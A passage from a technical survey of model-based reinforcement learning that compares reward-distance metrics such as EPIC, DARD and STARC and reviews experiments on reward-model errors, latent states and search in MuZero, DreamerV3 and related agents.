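EPIC's standard form also requires rewards for impossible moves, such as jumping from A straight to the goal. A learned reward has no training data for these. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a household robot teleporting across a room. It proposes an alternative, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), which draws next states from a model of the environment, so it queries the reward function mostly on possible moves.

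In a task of steering between bouncing balls, a reward that was correct up to shaping for possible moves and random for impossible ones had an EPIC distance of 0.64 from the true reward and a DARD distance of 0. In a task with a robot arm, agents trained on a fitted reward model scored 82.3, and agents trained on a model learned from preferences scored 32.8. The EPIC distance from the true reward was nevertheless slightly smaller for the preference model (0.165) than for the fitted model (0.182), while the DARD distances gave the right order. However, DARD becomes sensitive to noise when all nearby moves have almost the same reward.

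STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), from Skalse and colleagues, relies on the fact that two reward functions rank all policies the same way in a given environment if and only if they differ by potential shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and S′-redistribution. S′-redistribution changes the rewards for particular outcomes of an action but keeps the action's average reward the same. For example, an action that gives a reward of 0 or 2 on a coin flip is equivalent to one that always gives 1. Impossible outcomes don't affect the average, so their rewards can be anything. S′-redistribution matters for an agent like MuZero, whose reward model takes only a state and an action as input. The model's best prediction for the coin flip is 1, and comparing that with the 0 or 2 that actually came up would wrongly suggest an error.

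One of STARC's standard forms is

c(R)(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′) − V(s) ]

where V is the value of some fixed policy under the reward function R. This is the average of the quantity δ in the test of Demski's criterion. In the chain, take the policy that always moves on. Both the true and the shaped rewards then become 0 for moving on and −0.1 for waiting in B, which is the cost of the delay. STARC divides each standard form by its overall size and measures the distance between the results.

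The STARC distance between two rewards is zero exactly when they rank policies the same way. Skalse and colleagues also prove that it puts an upper bound on the return an agent can lose by choosing policies with the wrong reward, and that a large distance means a large loss is possible. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, STARC's correlation with the actual loss was 0.86, compared with 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD. The distance is harder to estimate in larger environments. In a robot-arm task, the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped version of it was 0.90, although the correct distance is 0. The estimate for the exact opposite of the true reward was 1.71. The estimates ranked the two rewards correctly, but 0.90 was too far from 0 to show that the shaped reward was equivalent to the true one.

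STARC's dependence on the environment can mislead studies of goal misgeneralization. While the gate in the column of cells is closed, no move enters the top exit, so the STARC distance between the correct reward and the faulty one is zero. Once the gate opens, the distance is positive. Skalse and colleagues recommend using the transitions of the environment where the reward will be used, which for a planning agent is the changed environment, not the training environment. EPIC could register the faulty prediction while the gate was still closed, provided that its random states included the exit. EPIC also compares rewards on impossible moves, which makes it unreliable in the example of the teleporting robots but useful here, because some moves that are impossible in training will become possible later.

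### Latent states and faulty world models

All three distances assume that both rewards are functions of the same states. The environment's reward depends on real states, but the reward models in MuZero and Dreamer take latent states, so Byrnes's original point about inputs still matters. For a single step, the experimenter can easily fix this by feeding the agent real observations, letting it compute the latent state, supplying an action and recording the predicted reward. The whole calculation is then a function of real observations and actions, and can be used in any of the comparisons above. But if the latent state doesn't record the color of a door, the reward model cannot respond to the color, and the resulting error comes from the part of the agent that computes the latent state.

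Further along an imagined path, the latent state comes from the world model. The experimenter can carry out the same actions in the real environment and compare the rewards, but a mismatch could come from the world model or the reward model. To find out which, the experimenter can compute a new latent state from the real observation at that point and run the reward model on it. If the predicted reward is now right, the error probably came from the world model.

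A faulty world model can also make a planner act differently on equivalent rewards, even though they rank policies identically in the real environment. Suppose the agent in A can either go through B or exit for a reward of 0.5. Going through B is better, since it returns 0.9, but the world model wrongly predicts that the move toward B ends the episode at once. With the true reward of 0 for that move, the planner computes a return of 0 and takes the exit. With the shaped reward of 4.5, it heads for B, because the predicted path omits the later reward of −4 that offsets the 4.5.

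Demski's two versions of the Bellman criterion therefore have different uses. An experimenter should rank policies using the actual environment to check whether the agent's reward is right, and using the agent's own world model to predict what the agent will do. Using that world model to compare rewards as well would be convenient but risky. Wulfe and colleagues warn that small errors in a learned model's predicted states can make different rewards look equivalent. In their robot-arm task, with moves from an expert, replacing the simulator with a learned model lowered the fitted reward's distance from 0.184 to 0.143, which they traced to such errors.

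### World models that are right only about value

The method of comparing rewards along the same sequence of actions works even if the imagined states make no sense. This is fortunate, because MuZero's training doesn't require them to. The theory behind this is the principle of value equivalence, which Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, introduced. They start from one step of policy evaluation. For a policy π and any function v that gives each state a number, let

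T_π v(s) = E[ r(s, A) + γv(S′) ]

where the policy chooses A and the environment determines S′. A learned model has its own version of this operation, with its own rewards and transitions. The model is value equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies and a set of functions, if both versions give the same result for every policy and function in the two sets.

Adding policies or functions rules out more models, until only a perfect model of the environment is left, but small sets rule out very little. With 100 states and 4 actions, a table of transition probabilities has 39,600 free numbers. In Grimm and colleagues' analysis, requiring a model to give the right results for 4 sufficiently different policies and 10 independent functions still leaves up to 36,000 of them free.

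*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) considers models that give the correct value for every policy in a set but need not give correct results for arbitrary functions. Even if the set includes all policies, many models may qualify. Suppose clouds drift across the background of a maze without affecting movement or reward. A qualifying model can freeze the clouds, reverse them or leave them out. Any policy that is best in the model is also best in the maze, because the model gives every policy its correct value. A picture decoded from the model's imagined states might therefore show clouds moving in ways they never do in the maze, and a researcher could learn nothing about the agent's objective from that difference.

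A proper value-equivalent model can even predict the wrong rewards. Suppose a model of the original chain, where the agent can only move on, predicts a reward of 0.9 for leaving A and then ends the episode. Its values for A and B, 0.9 and 1, are both correct, although the true reward for leaving A is 0. If the agent can also wait in B, the model's value for A can be wrong. A policy that waits in B forever has a true return of 0 from A, but the model still predicts 0.9.

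MuZero's reward loss would penalize this model as soon as the agent left A and received 0. Value equivalence is therefore mainly a reason to distrust MuZero's imagined states, and much less a reason to distrust its predicted rewards. A VIN, which Grimm and colleagues also describe as an example of value equivalence, usually has no reward loss to penalize such an error.

The 2021 paper proves that, under mild assumptions, MuZero's training loss is an upper bound on a measure of how far its model is from proper value equivalence. Training can therefore bring the model closer, but He, Moerland and colleagues found in *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) that a trained agent is only roughly value equivalent.

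### Bias in random environments

Another problem with MuZero's loss is that it doesn't recover the correct value function when the same action can have different results. *λ-models* (2023) shows that this happens even if the agent has the correct world model and a network that can represent that function.

Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a room worth 10 or a room worth 0, and the agent's world model samples one of the two with the correct probabilities. Training compares the value of the imagined room with the return that followed in the real one, which is a different room half the time. The imagined good room therefore gets targets of 10 and 0 equally often, which average 5. When the agent enters the good room and computes its latent state from observation, the target is 10. If both kinds of example count equally, the learned value settles at 7.5 for the good room and,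 by the same argument, at 2.5 for the bad one. An agent in the good room would then leave it for a guaranteed reward of 8. Someone who read the learned values as preferences would conclude that the agent cares too little about the good room, even though its reward model could be perfect.

The world model is also affected. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (2025) proves that, when a world model samples its predictions, losses like MuZero's favor models with little variation, even if those models give the wrong values. The same two rooms have correct values of 10 and 0. The correct world model has a squared error of 100 whenever the imagined and real rooms differ, which is half the time, so its average error is 50. A model that always predicts some third room worth 4 has errors of 36 and 16, an average of 26. Training would therefore select the second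 model, although it values the action at 4 instead of the correct 5.

The paper proposes a corrected loss, and its experiments indicate that the correction matters for learning well with random models. In the example, subtracting the variance of the model's own predictions from the loss is enough. This variance is 25 for the correct model and 0 for the other, so the correct model then has the lower loss, 25 compared with 26.

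The original MuZero predicts a single next latent state instead of sampling one. This avoids the preference for models with little variation, but it means the agent can't represent several possible outcomes separately. *λ-models* acknowledges that MuZero's loss may still work well in some random environments. It finds the algorithm sound in deterministic environments, so an experimenter who finds a wrong learned value there can rule out this bias and look for the cause in the training data, the network or the reward model.

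## Measurements of what trained reward models predict

The most direct way to compare a learned reward with the environment reward is to run a trained agent, record both at every step and plot them together. In *DreamSmooth*, Lee, Abbeel and Lee (2023) did this for DreamerV3 and found that its reward model missed many of the rewards that defined the task. The errors occurred on the tasks the agent had trained on, where the environment had supplied the correct rewards.

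### Rewards missing from DreamerV3's predictions

Lee and colleagues chose four tasks in which large rewards are rare. In RoboDesk, a robot arm has to push one block into a bin, push another off the table and press a button, in that order. The agent usually gets between 0 and 10 per step for making progress, and 300 for finishing each part. In Hand, a robot hand turns a block to a series of orientations and gets 300 for each one. In Earthmoving, a wheel loader picks up rocks and drops them into a dump truck. Crafter gives a reward of 1 the first time the agent achieves each of 22 goals, such as collecting water.

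In plots of an evaluation episode from each task, the environment returns large rewards where the predicted reward shows no matching jump. This is partly because the frames just before and after a reward look almost the same. In Earthmoving, for example, the camera doesn't show exactly when a rock touches the truck. But the reward model also missed most kinds of reward in Crafter, which the paper describes as deterministic and fully observable.

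The agents failed at the same parts of the tasks where their reward models predicted poorly. In RoboDesk, the reward model did not reliably predict the reward for finishing the second part, and the agent learned the first part and then got stuck. In Earthmoving, the model failed to predict the rewards for dumping rocks, and the agent often dropped them outside the truck. This is expected because Dreamer's policy learns only from predicted rewards.

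Causation could also run the other way, since an agent that rarely finishes the second part gives its reward model few examples to learn from. To test this, Lee and colleagues made half of the training sequences contain a rare reward. The agent did better on RoboDesk, but it learned more slowly than with the remedy they eventually proposed, so a shortage of examples is only part of the explanation. Making the reward model larger had almost no effect.

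DreamerV3's learned reward was already wrong in training. This is a simpler fault than goal misgeneralization, and an experimenter can find it without changing the environment. In the maze agent's case of goal misgeneralization, the agent learned "red" instead of "door", an objective that fit its training perfectly.

### How the loss function favors omission

Lee and colleagues suggest that the loss function causes this failure. Reward models often train on mean squared error, which counts a mistimed reward twice, once at the step where the model predicted it and once at the step where it arrived. Suppose an episode of 1,000 steps contains a single reward of 1. A model that always predicts 0 is wrong by 1 on one step, so its mean squared error is 0.001. A model that predicts the full reward one step late is wrong by 1 on two steps, so its error is 0.002. The first model has the lower loss,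 even though it omits the entire objective.

A model can also spread its prediction over several steps. If the reward is equally likely to arrive on any of n steps, the best prediction is 1/n on each of them, and the mean squared error is (1 − 1/n) / 1,000. With three possible steps, the error is 0.00067, and the three predictions still add up to 1, so a planner that sums them is barely affected. With 100 possible steps, the error is 0.00099, only 1% lower than always predicting 0, so training only weakly favors spreading the prediction. Squared error therefore explains a model's complete omission of a reward only when the reward's timing is very uncertain.

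Compressing the rewards makes hedging less useful. Following DreamerV3, Lee and colleagues trained their RoboDesk reward models on a logarithmic scale, on which a positive reward r becomes ln(1 + r). A bonus of 300 becomes 5.71 on this scale. If the bonus is equally likely to arrive on any of three steps, and other rewards are ignored, the best squared-error prediction for each step is a third of 5.71, or 1.90, which converts back to a reward of only 5.7. The three predictions then add up to about 17 instead of 300. Absolute error is even worse, because its best prediction is the median, which is 0 whenever a step has less than a 50% chance of the reward. In the RoboDesk tests, switching to absolute error significantly lowered the agent's performance.

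DreamerV3 normally uses a third loss and, like MuZero, assigns probabilities to a range of possible reward sizes. Rewards remained difficult to predict with all three losses, so the way squared error is calculated cannot fully explain the difficulty.

### Better predictions and a lower score

The remedy in *DreamSmooth* is to blur the rewards over time. After each episode, the algorithm replaces every reward with a weighted average of the rewards around it, using weights that sum to 1, and the agent trains only on the result. Spread evenly over nine steps, the single reward of 1 becomes nine rewards of 1/9. The mean squared errors over 1,000 steps are then:

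| Prediction | Original reward | Smoothed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0.001 | 0.00011 |
| Correct size, one step late | 0.002 | 0.00002 |

With smoothing, even a prediction that comes four steps late has a lower error than predicting nothing.

Lee and colleagues tried smoothing the rewards with even weights, Gaussian weights (a bell curve centered on the current step) and an exponential average that uses only past rewards. The first two greatly improved DreamerV3's results on RoboDesk, Hand and Earthmoving. Smoothing also helped TD-MPC, which uses its reward model to plan at decision time, on the Hand task. These results are the best evidence that the missing rewards caused the failures in behavior, but they are not quite conclusive because smoothing also changes the rewards that the policy is trained to maximize.

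In Crafter, smoothing improved predictions for 15 of the 19 goals that the agents achieved. A prediction counts as a success if it is more than half of the target reward at the exact step. With the Gaussian weights used in Crafter, a reward of 1 has a smoothed peak of about 0.13, so a prediction of 0.1 would count as a success for the smoothed agent and a failure for the original one. The measure also ignores rewards that the model predicts where there are none.

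Those false rewards probably matter, because Gaussian and even smoothing both lowered the agent's Crafter score below that of unmodified DreamerV3. Lee and colleagues suspected that the reward model had to predict rewards before they happened, and so predicted many that never came. When they tested two one-sided versions of even smoothing, the version that used only past rewards scored best, the two-sided version second and the version that used only future rewards last. The plots also showed more false rewards in the versions that used future rewards. If a model predicts a reward of 0.1 on each of 20 steps where nothing happens, those predictions add up to twice the reward for one real achievement.

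This result fits the theory of potential shaping. Lee and colleagues prove that exponential smoothing of past rewards is a form of shaping, and so leaves the best policy unchanged, if the state includes the episode's history. The proof doesn't cover smoothing with future rewards, which depend on what the policy does next. Someone auditing the agent will find that a smoothed reward model's predictions differ from the environment's rewards on many individual steps, even when the model is working as intended.

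### Looking inside MuZero's latent states

A predicted reward is easier to interpret if the researcher knows what situation it refers to. This is hard to know in MuZero, because training doesn't require latent states to resemble real ones. De Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing MuZero Models*, studied the problem in MountainCar, a task where an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. Their model's latent state had only four numbers, which they projected into three dimensions and colored by learned value.

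The latent space largely preserved the car's position and speed, although MuZero was never trained to reproduce them. MuZero also placed states with similar positions and speeds far apart in this space if their values were very different. Such states can differ in value because the car may need many moves to get from one to the other.

De Vries and colleagues then traced one successful run through the latent space twice, first by encoding every real observation, then by encoding only the first one and using the dynamics function to produce the later states from the same actions. The two paths ran through different regions when they should have coincided, and repeated experiments gave the same result. MuZero's reward model can therefore receive quite different inputs for the same real situation, so testing it only on encoded observations may reveal little about the rewards it predicts deep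 in a search.

A penalty on the distance between the two paths brought them closer together. It also sped up learning in MountainCar, but not in CartPole, a pole-balancing task. Despite the mismatch, all versions of the agent still solved MountainCar when they received a real observation only once every 10 steps. One version with the penalty solved it with gaps of up to 200 steps, though this result comes from a single run.

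In *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024), Guei, Ju and colleagues trained MuZero with a decoder that turns latent states back into pictures. They used 9 × 9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row), and the Atari games Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. In the board games, the decoded positions stayed close to the real game even when the dynamics function ran from the first move to the last. In the Atari games, the decoded pictures stayed close for five steps, the number of steps MuZero predicts ahead in training, and then drifted. Decoding was also worse for positions from early in training, which the final agent no longer encountered.

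A latent state can contain information that is missing from a blurry reconstruction. The decoder could not reproduce the ball in Breakout, yet the agent averaged 359 points, which would be hard to do without tracking the ball. The ball covers so few pixels that leaving it out barely affects the decoder's average error. Similarly, missing a rare reward barely affects a reward model's average error.

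Probes are less affected by an object's size. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) used them on two other world models, IRIS and DIAMOND, trained on Breakout and Pong, and recovered the positions of objects and the score. Zhang also shifted the models' internal states in the directions the probes had identified, and the models' predictions changed accordingly. The probes alone would have shown only that the information was present, not that the models used it.

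Guei and colleagues measured reward errors in the Atari games too. In Pong, the errors spiked at regular intervals because the model predicted rewards before or after the points were scored. *DreamSmooth* reports the same timing problem, but it did little harm here, since the agent averaged 19.65 points out of a possible 21.

In the board games, where the learned value has to represent the whole objective, MuZero's search often continues past the end of a game. In one Gomoku search, Black completes five in a row, then White does too in an imagined continuation, and the learned value still favors Black. In this case at least, the value tracked who won first rather than which lines were on the board. Across 500 games, the values stayed accurate for about 10 steps past the end.

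Guei and colleagues also examined why MuZero plays well with a flawed model. In Go, values that are too high and too low partly cancel when the search averages them. In Pong, the errors stayed small, but averaging made no difference, which suggests that they were mostly in the same direction. Larger searches made the agent stronger in both board games. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, scores fell once the search reached thousands of simulations, possibly because errors built up along the longer paths.

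### Comparing imagined rewards with real ones

*Dreamer-SAC* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared 512 real and imagined runs of a driving agent with a Dreamer-style world model, using the same actions in both. The average error in predicted reward grew from 0.86 on the first imagined step to 3.70 on the fifth. The model predicted common rewards well but predicted large penalties, such as the 40 points for a crash, too often. If it wrongly predicted a crash about 9% of the time, that alone would produce an average error of 3.7. DreamerV3's reward model had left out rare rewards, so rarity does not always cause the same kind of error.

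As *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) explains, errors can grow in this way even if the reward model is accurate for one step, because the latent states it receives drift away from the real ones. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, separate the two sources of error, the reward model and the world model, in a formula. In a deterministic environment, a policy's imagined and real returns differ by at most

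ε_r / (1 − γ) + γL_r(1 + L_π) ε_f / [ (1 − γ)(1 − γL_f(1 + L_π)) ]

Here ε_r is the largest error in a predicted reward and ε_f is the largest error in a predicted next state. L_r, L_π and L_f limit how sharply the reward, the policy and the next state can change when their inputs change slightly. With γ = 0.9, L_r = 1 and L_π = L_f = 0.5, each unit of reward error can change the return by 10, and each unit of state error can change it by about 42.

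The formula describes the worst case and applies only when γL_f(1 + L_π) is below 1. In 525 tests on simple systems, the typical limit was about 65 times the actual difference. A more practical result in the same paper is that random reward errors that average zero cancel out over many imagined episodes, while systematic errors do not. DreamerV3's missing rewards are systematic errors, so more imagined practice would not make up for them.

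Kong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting Imagined Futures*, measured the world model's errors separately from the reward model's. They ran short sequences of robot actions in a simulator and in a world model that generates video, which gave 32,000 matched pairs for training and testing. A fixed formula scored each real outcome, and a reward model learned to predict the score. In the main test, the reward model had to pick the best of five sequences from the same starting point. It succeeded 33% of the time with imagined video, 51% with recorded video of the real outcome, and 30% with only the first image, the instruction and the actions. The world model's errors therefore lowered its accuracy by about 18 percentage points, but the reward model still picked wrongly about half the time with video of the real outcome.

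Choosing the sequence with the highest predicted reward also tends to select overestimates. In 310 of 384 test situations, the reward model predicted a higher reward for a new sequence than for the existing one, but in 219 of these the new sequence was worse. The average score still rose from 0.444 to 0.460 because the improvements were larger than the losses.

Average accuracy can hide this problem. *GroundedDream* (2026) tests a classifier that supplies the reward for robot policies trained in imagination. On 500 recorded attempts, it classified 94% correctly but labeled 24 of the 224 failures as successes. It also labeled 8 of the 276 successes as failures, which partly offset the first error, so its estimate of the success rate was only about 3 percentage points too high. The overestimate could be much larger for a policy trained on this reward, because training would favor whichever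 failures the classifier labels as successes.

A planner needs only the correct ranking of its options, not exact rewards. *DREAMSTEER* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.66 between a value model's scores for real video clips and for matching imagined ones, and describes this as sufficient for ranking. That may be optimistic, because Kong and colleagues' reward model ordered only 58% of pairs correctly when both options started from the same point, as a planner's options do.

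### From predictions to objectives

Some audits find only small errors. *Dream-MPC* (2026) describes an agent that plans by adjusting its actions to increase the predicted return. On a task of swinging up a two-part pendulum, its predicted and actual returns differed only slightly. But this comparison covers only the actions the agent chose. Suppose the top exit in the column of cells is open and gives a reward of 2, but the reward model predicts 0. An agent that starts in C walks down, expects a reward of 1 and receives 1. Its predictions will match its rewards for as long as it keeps doing this. An agent discovers an overestimate by acting on it, but an underestimate can lead it to avoid the action that would reveal the error. Running the rejected options as well, as Kong and colleagues did, can reveal these underestimates.

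When an audit finds an error, the cause may be unrelated to what the agent's reward function favors. Kieto (2026), in *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, trained a policy inside a learned model of a battle game between two teams of five heroes. People wrote the reward formula, which gave 100 for a win, and the world model predicted the events that the formula scored. Two training runs repeatedly reached about 30 wins in 60 real games, then fell to between zero and eight within a few updates. The policy had learned to stop fighting. Kieto explains that the world model predicted too much experience, which earns reward, for playing safely, and that a penalty for dying made fights look even worse.

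Someone who watched these games might have concluded that the agent valued safety over winning. Checking the imagined rewards would not have corrected that impression, because they correlated only weakly with the number of real wins during the collapse (0.23). The numbers of real kills and deaths correlated strongly with the number of real wins (0.84 and 0.82).

The world model had also passed an earlier check, predicting the right number of destroyed towers on games like those it had trained on. But it predicted 1.79 times too many on the policy's own games. Retraining on those games reduced the figure to 1.16. In a controlled comparison, policies trained in the retrained model won 58% of their real games from the stronger side of the map, compared with 49% for policies trained in the original model.

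Background planners are also hard to audit because the final world model and reward model may not be the ones that shaped the policy. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, trained five agents, froze their final models and trained a new policy from scratch inside each one. Pong scores run from −21 to 21. The original DreamerV3 agent scored −5.5, and the new policy scored −20.9. For STORM, another agent of this kind, the score fell from 18.7 to −21. In tests of four of the agents on 26 Atari games, the new policies also scored lower than the originals in most games.

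The frozen models looked fine when the original policies controlled them. With an outside policy in control, balls vanished or changed direction for no reason. Similarly, He and colleagues found that MuZero's model becomes less accurate for policies further from those that collected its data. Lu and colleagues suggest that the original policies succeeded partly because their models kept adapting to new experience. Freezing the models partway through training hurt DreamerV3 and DIAMOND but not Simulus, so this adaptation explains only some of the gap. Each result comes from a single training run per agent. Even so, a policy that does exactly what DreamerV3's final models reward would be a poor guide to what the trained agent does.

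## Experiments that change MuZero's planner

In the Pong experiments, some agents played well even though new policies trained inside their final models played badly. Comparing an agent's predicted rewards with the real ones therefore doesn't show how much the predictions affect its choices. To measure that, researchers have to change part of the planner and see whether the behavior changes. MuZero suits such experiments because its search uses a world model, a learned value and a policy prior, and an experimenter can replace any of these after training.

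### Where MuZero's model is accurate

He and colleagues trained 30 MuZero agents on the pole-balancing task Cart Pole, 30 on a deterministic version of the spacecraft game Lunar Lander, and 20 on Breakout. They saved copies of each agent at several points in training. To test a model, they started from a real state, chose a sequence of h actions and computed the value prediction error:

| Σ γᵏrₖ − Σ γᵏr̂ₖ |

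Here r is the environment's reward at each step, r̂ is the reward the model predicts, and both sums run over the h steps. Suppose Cart Pole gives a reward of 1 for every step the pole stays up. If the model expects the pole to stay up for ten steps but it falls after six, the error is about 4. The measure leaves out the learned value, so it tests the reward model and the world model together. For a whole policy, He and colleagues first averaged the differences over the action sequences the policy would choose and then took the absolute value, so overestimates and underestimates can cancel.

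When the models evaluated the agents' own behavior, the error was close to zero over short horizons. It grew steadily up to the number of steps the models predict ahead in training (ten in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, five in Breakout). MuZero's model is therefore not fully value equivalent even for the policy that collected its data.

He and colleagues then evaluated every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other two games. In all three, the less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the larger the model's error. They also used the model from one point in training to evaluate the same agent's policy from another point. Each model was most accurate for the policy from the same point in training, and early models in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander were very inaccurate for later policies. If a model doesn't predict more reward for a better policy, searching more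 deeply in that model won't find that policy. The pattern was weaker in Breakout, possibly because five steps are too few for the policies to earn different rewards.

### Searching without the policy prior

To see how these errors affect planning, He and colleagues changed the search. They replaced the learned value with random play inside the model, so that only predicted rewards determined how the search rated a line of play. They ran this search with either the policy prior or a uniform prior, which gives every action the same probability.

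| Environment | Learned model, uniform prior | Learned model, policy prior |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | Worked to some degree | Better than the prior alone |
| Lunar Lander | Failed completely | Better than the prior alone |
| Breakout | Failed completely | No better than the prior alone |

They also ran the same searches with the environment's true rules in place of the learned model. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, removing the prior then did less damage, and extra simulations made up for it more quickly. The failures in these two environments therefore came largely from the learned model. Breakout is harder to interpret, because removing the prior did no more damage with the learned model than with the true rules.

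A policy prior is usually meant to save time by directing the search to promising actions. He et al. found that it also keeps the search away from actions the model predicts badly. In Cart Pole, after 2,000 training steps, the model's prediction errors were smaller on paths explored with the policy prior than on those explored with a uniform prior. An audit that tests a reward model on random actions may therefore find large errors that rarely affect the agent.

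### What search adds in eight tasks

In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) separated three uses of MuZero's search: producing training targets for the policy prior, choosing the actions that generate training data, and choosing actions after training. They trained versions of MuZero that used the search for only some of these. When a version didn't use the search to choose actions, it sampled them from the policy prior.

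They used eight tasks: the Atari games Hero and Ms. Pacman, a simplified game called Minipacman, Sokoban, Go on a 9 × 9 board, and three simulated control tasks. In Acrobot the agent balances a double pendulum, in Cheetah it runs, and in Humanoid it stands up. The table shows median scores on a scale where 0 is an untrained agent and 100 is the full MuZero.

| Task | Search for targets only | Search for training data only | Search for both, but not after training |
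|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 91.9 | 109.4 | 100.3 |
| Minipacman | 67.6 | 104.9 | 96.8 |
| Cheetah | 88.8 | 75.7 | 94.8 |
| Ms. Pacman | 46.0 | 57.7 | 92.5 |
| Sokoban | 69.4 | 0.0 | 88.1 |
| Humanoid | 77.3 | 86.2 | 87.7 |
| 9 × 9 Go | 48.8 | 34.5 | 55.5 |
| Acrobot | −0.1 | 27.7 | 32.6 |
| Median | 68.5 | 66.7 | 90.3 |

A version that never looked more than one step ahead, even in training, had a median of 46.7. Most of the benefit of search therefore comes during training. In six of the eight tasks, an agent that trained with search and then stopped using it kept at least 87% of the full score. The exceptions were Acrobot, where the score fell from 620 to 203, and Go, where the win rate against a strong amateur-level program fell from 72% to 40%.

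When Hamrick and colleagues limited the search used in training to two steps ahead, the policy prior still performed reasonably well in Sokoban and Go, the two tasks that seem to need the most planning. In Minipacman, deeper searches made the prior worse.

Extra search after training also did little to improve scores. In the seven tasks other than Go, the agents had trained with 10 to 50 simulations per move, and raising this to 625 lowered the median score by 4.7 percentage points. When Hamrick and colleagues replaced the learned model with the real simulator, larger searches raised the median by only about 2 points. The score in Ms. Pacman more than doubled, but the simulator also reveals when the ghosts will stop being edible, which the agent can't normally see. *Beyond Policy Alignment* cites similar work by Palenicek and colleagues, who found that looking further ahead brought diminishing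 gains even with a perfect model of the dynamics.

Hamrick and colleagues also replaced MuZero's tree search with breadth-first search, which tries every action at one depth before going deeper. Their version ignored the policy prior and chose the action with the highest estimated return. Scores collapsed, both with the learned model and with the simulator. With the simulator, the states and rewards were correct and the value function was the only learned part still in use, so the fault lay there. In Sokoban, which has five actions, an agent with five simulations tried each action once and picked the one whose result had the highest value. It did much worse than an agent that followed the prior.

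Their explanation is that the learned value is less accurate after actions the agent rarely takes, and that picking the highest estimate tends to select overestimates.

The prior and the value also limit what search can do in unfamiliar situations. Hamrick and colleagues trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on new ones. With the learned model, search helped very slightly up to 125 simulations, after which scores dropped sharply. Search with the simulator helped more, especially for agents that had seen few mazes, but scores still leveled off well below those of agents trained on the new type of maze. By contrast, *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (2021) found that both planning and extra training of the world model mattered for MuZero's performance on new levels of Procgen, a set of games with randomly generated levels.

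### Why the two studies disagree about search

Hamrick and colleagues found that search after training usually adds little, while He and colleagues found that MuZero played substantially better with search than without it throughout training. The choice of tasks probably explains some of the difference. He and colleagues' tasks included the control problems Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and Hamrick and colleagues also found a large benefit from search on Acrobot, a similar problem. He and colleagues also used very small networks for their two control tasks, with layers of only 16 units in Cart Pole, and a small policy network may be unable to store everything the search finds.

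How the agents sampled actions could also matter. MuZero raises each action's visit count to the power 1/T and normalizes the results into probabilities. In the Cart Pole experiments by He and colleagues, T was 0.25 late in training, so an action with 80% of the visits had a 99.6% chance of being chosen. The policy prior was trained on the original visit shares, so an agent that sampled from it would choose the other action about 20% of the time. Some of the apparent benefit of search in Cart Pole could therefore come from choosing the most-visited action more often. This can't explain the result in Breakout, where T stayed at 1.

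In Breakout, the normal search beat the prior, but the search that replaced the learned value with random play did not. The benefit in this game seems to depend more on the learned value than on predicted rewards, although random play may also be an especially poor way to judge positions there.

Other evidence from Atari supports Hamrick and colleagues. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero performed well with a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy prior. The benefit of search leveled off at around 100 simulations. In Go, MuZero kept improving as its search time increased to 10 seconds per move, 100 times as long as in training. *Muesli* (Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that matched MuZero's median Atari score while acting directly from its policy network. The agent learns a model like MuZero's but uses it to look only one step ahead,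 and only in training.

In both studies, search without the prior failed when it strayed from the agent's usual behavior. He and colleagues kept the learned rewards but removed the learned value, and Hamrick and colleagues did the reverse in their simulator test. The learned rewards and values that seem to express MuZero's objective are therefore least reliable for the actions its prior rules out.

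### How strongly the prior restrains the search

Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, worked out how much influence the prior has. They showed that the share of visits MuZero's search gives to each action approximates the shares y that maximize

Σ y(a)Q(a) − λ Σ P(a) log[ P(a) / y(a) ]

where

λ = c√N / (|A| + N)

Q is the estimated return and P is the policy prior. The first term is the expected return. The second is a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as the shares move away from the prior. N is the number of simulations, |A| is the number of actions and c is the exploration constant, about 1.25 in MuZero. As N grows, λ shrinks, and the estimated returns matter more. The solution is

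y(a) = λP(a) / (α − Q(a))

with α set so that the shares add up to 1. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) gives a simple interpretation: at these shares, every action has the same total of estimated return and exploration bonus. That total is α.

Suppose an agent has two actions. Action A has a prior of 0.9 and an estimated return of 0.5, while B has a prior of 0.1 and an estimated return of 0.6.

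| Simulations | λ | Share of visits to A | Share of visits to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.170 | 81% | 19% |
| 800 | 0.044 | 37% | 63% |

An agent that takes the most-visited action chooses A after 50 simulations and B after 800. The estimated returns are the same in both cases, so someone who knew only the returns would wrongly predict B after 50 simulations.

The formula assumes that the search has an estimated return for every action, but MuZero has to try an action to get one. Until then, it counts the action's return as zero. Suppose A has a prior of 0.95 and an estimated return of 0.5, and B has a prior of 0.05 and would return 1. After 50 simulations of A, B's score is only its exploration bonus, 1.25 × 0.05 × √50 ≈ 0.44, while A's score is about 0.66. The search first tries B after about 100 simulations, so with MuZero's usual Atari budget of 50, it never runs the reward model on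 B.

### Planners and policies in newer agents

Robot control researchers have recently found related problems in TD-MPC and its successors, which also combine a planner with a learned policy and value. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) describes a planner–policy mismatch, in which the planner chooses the agent's actions but training estimates values for the learned policy, which may behave differently.

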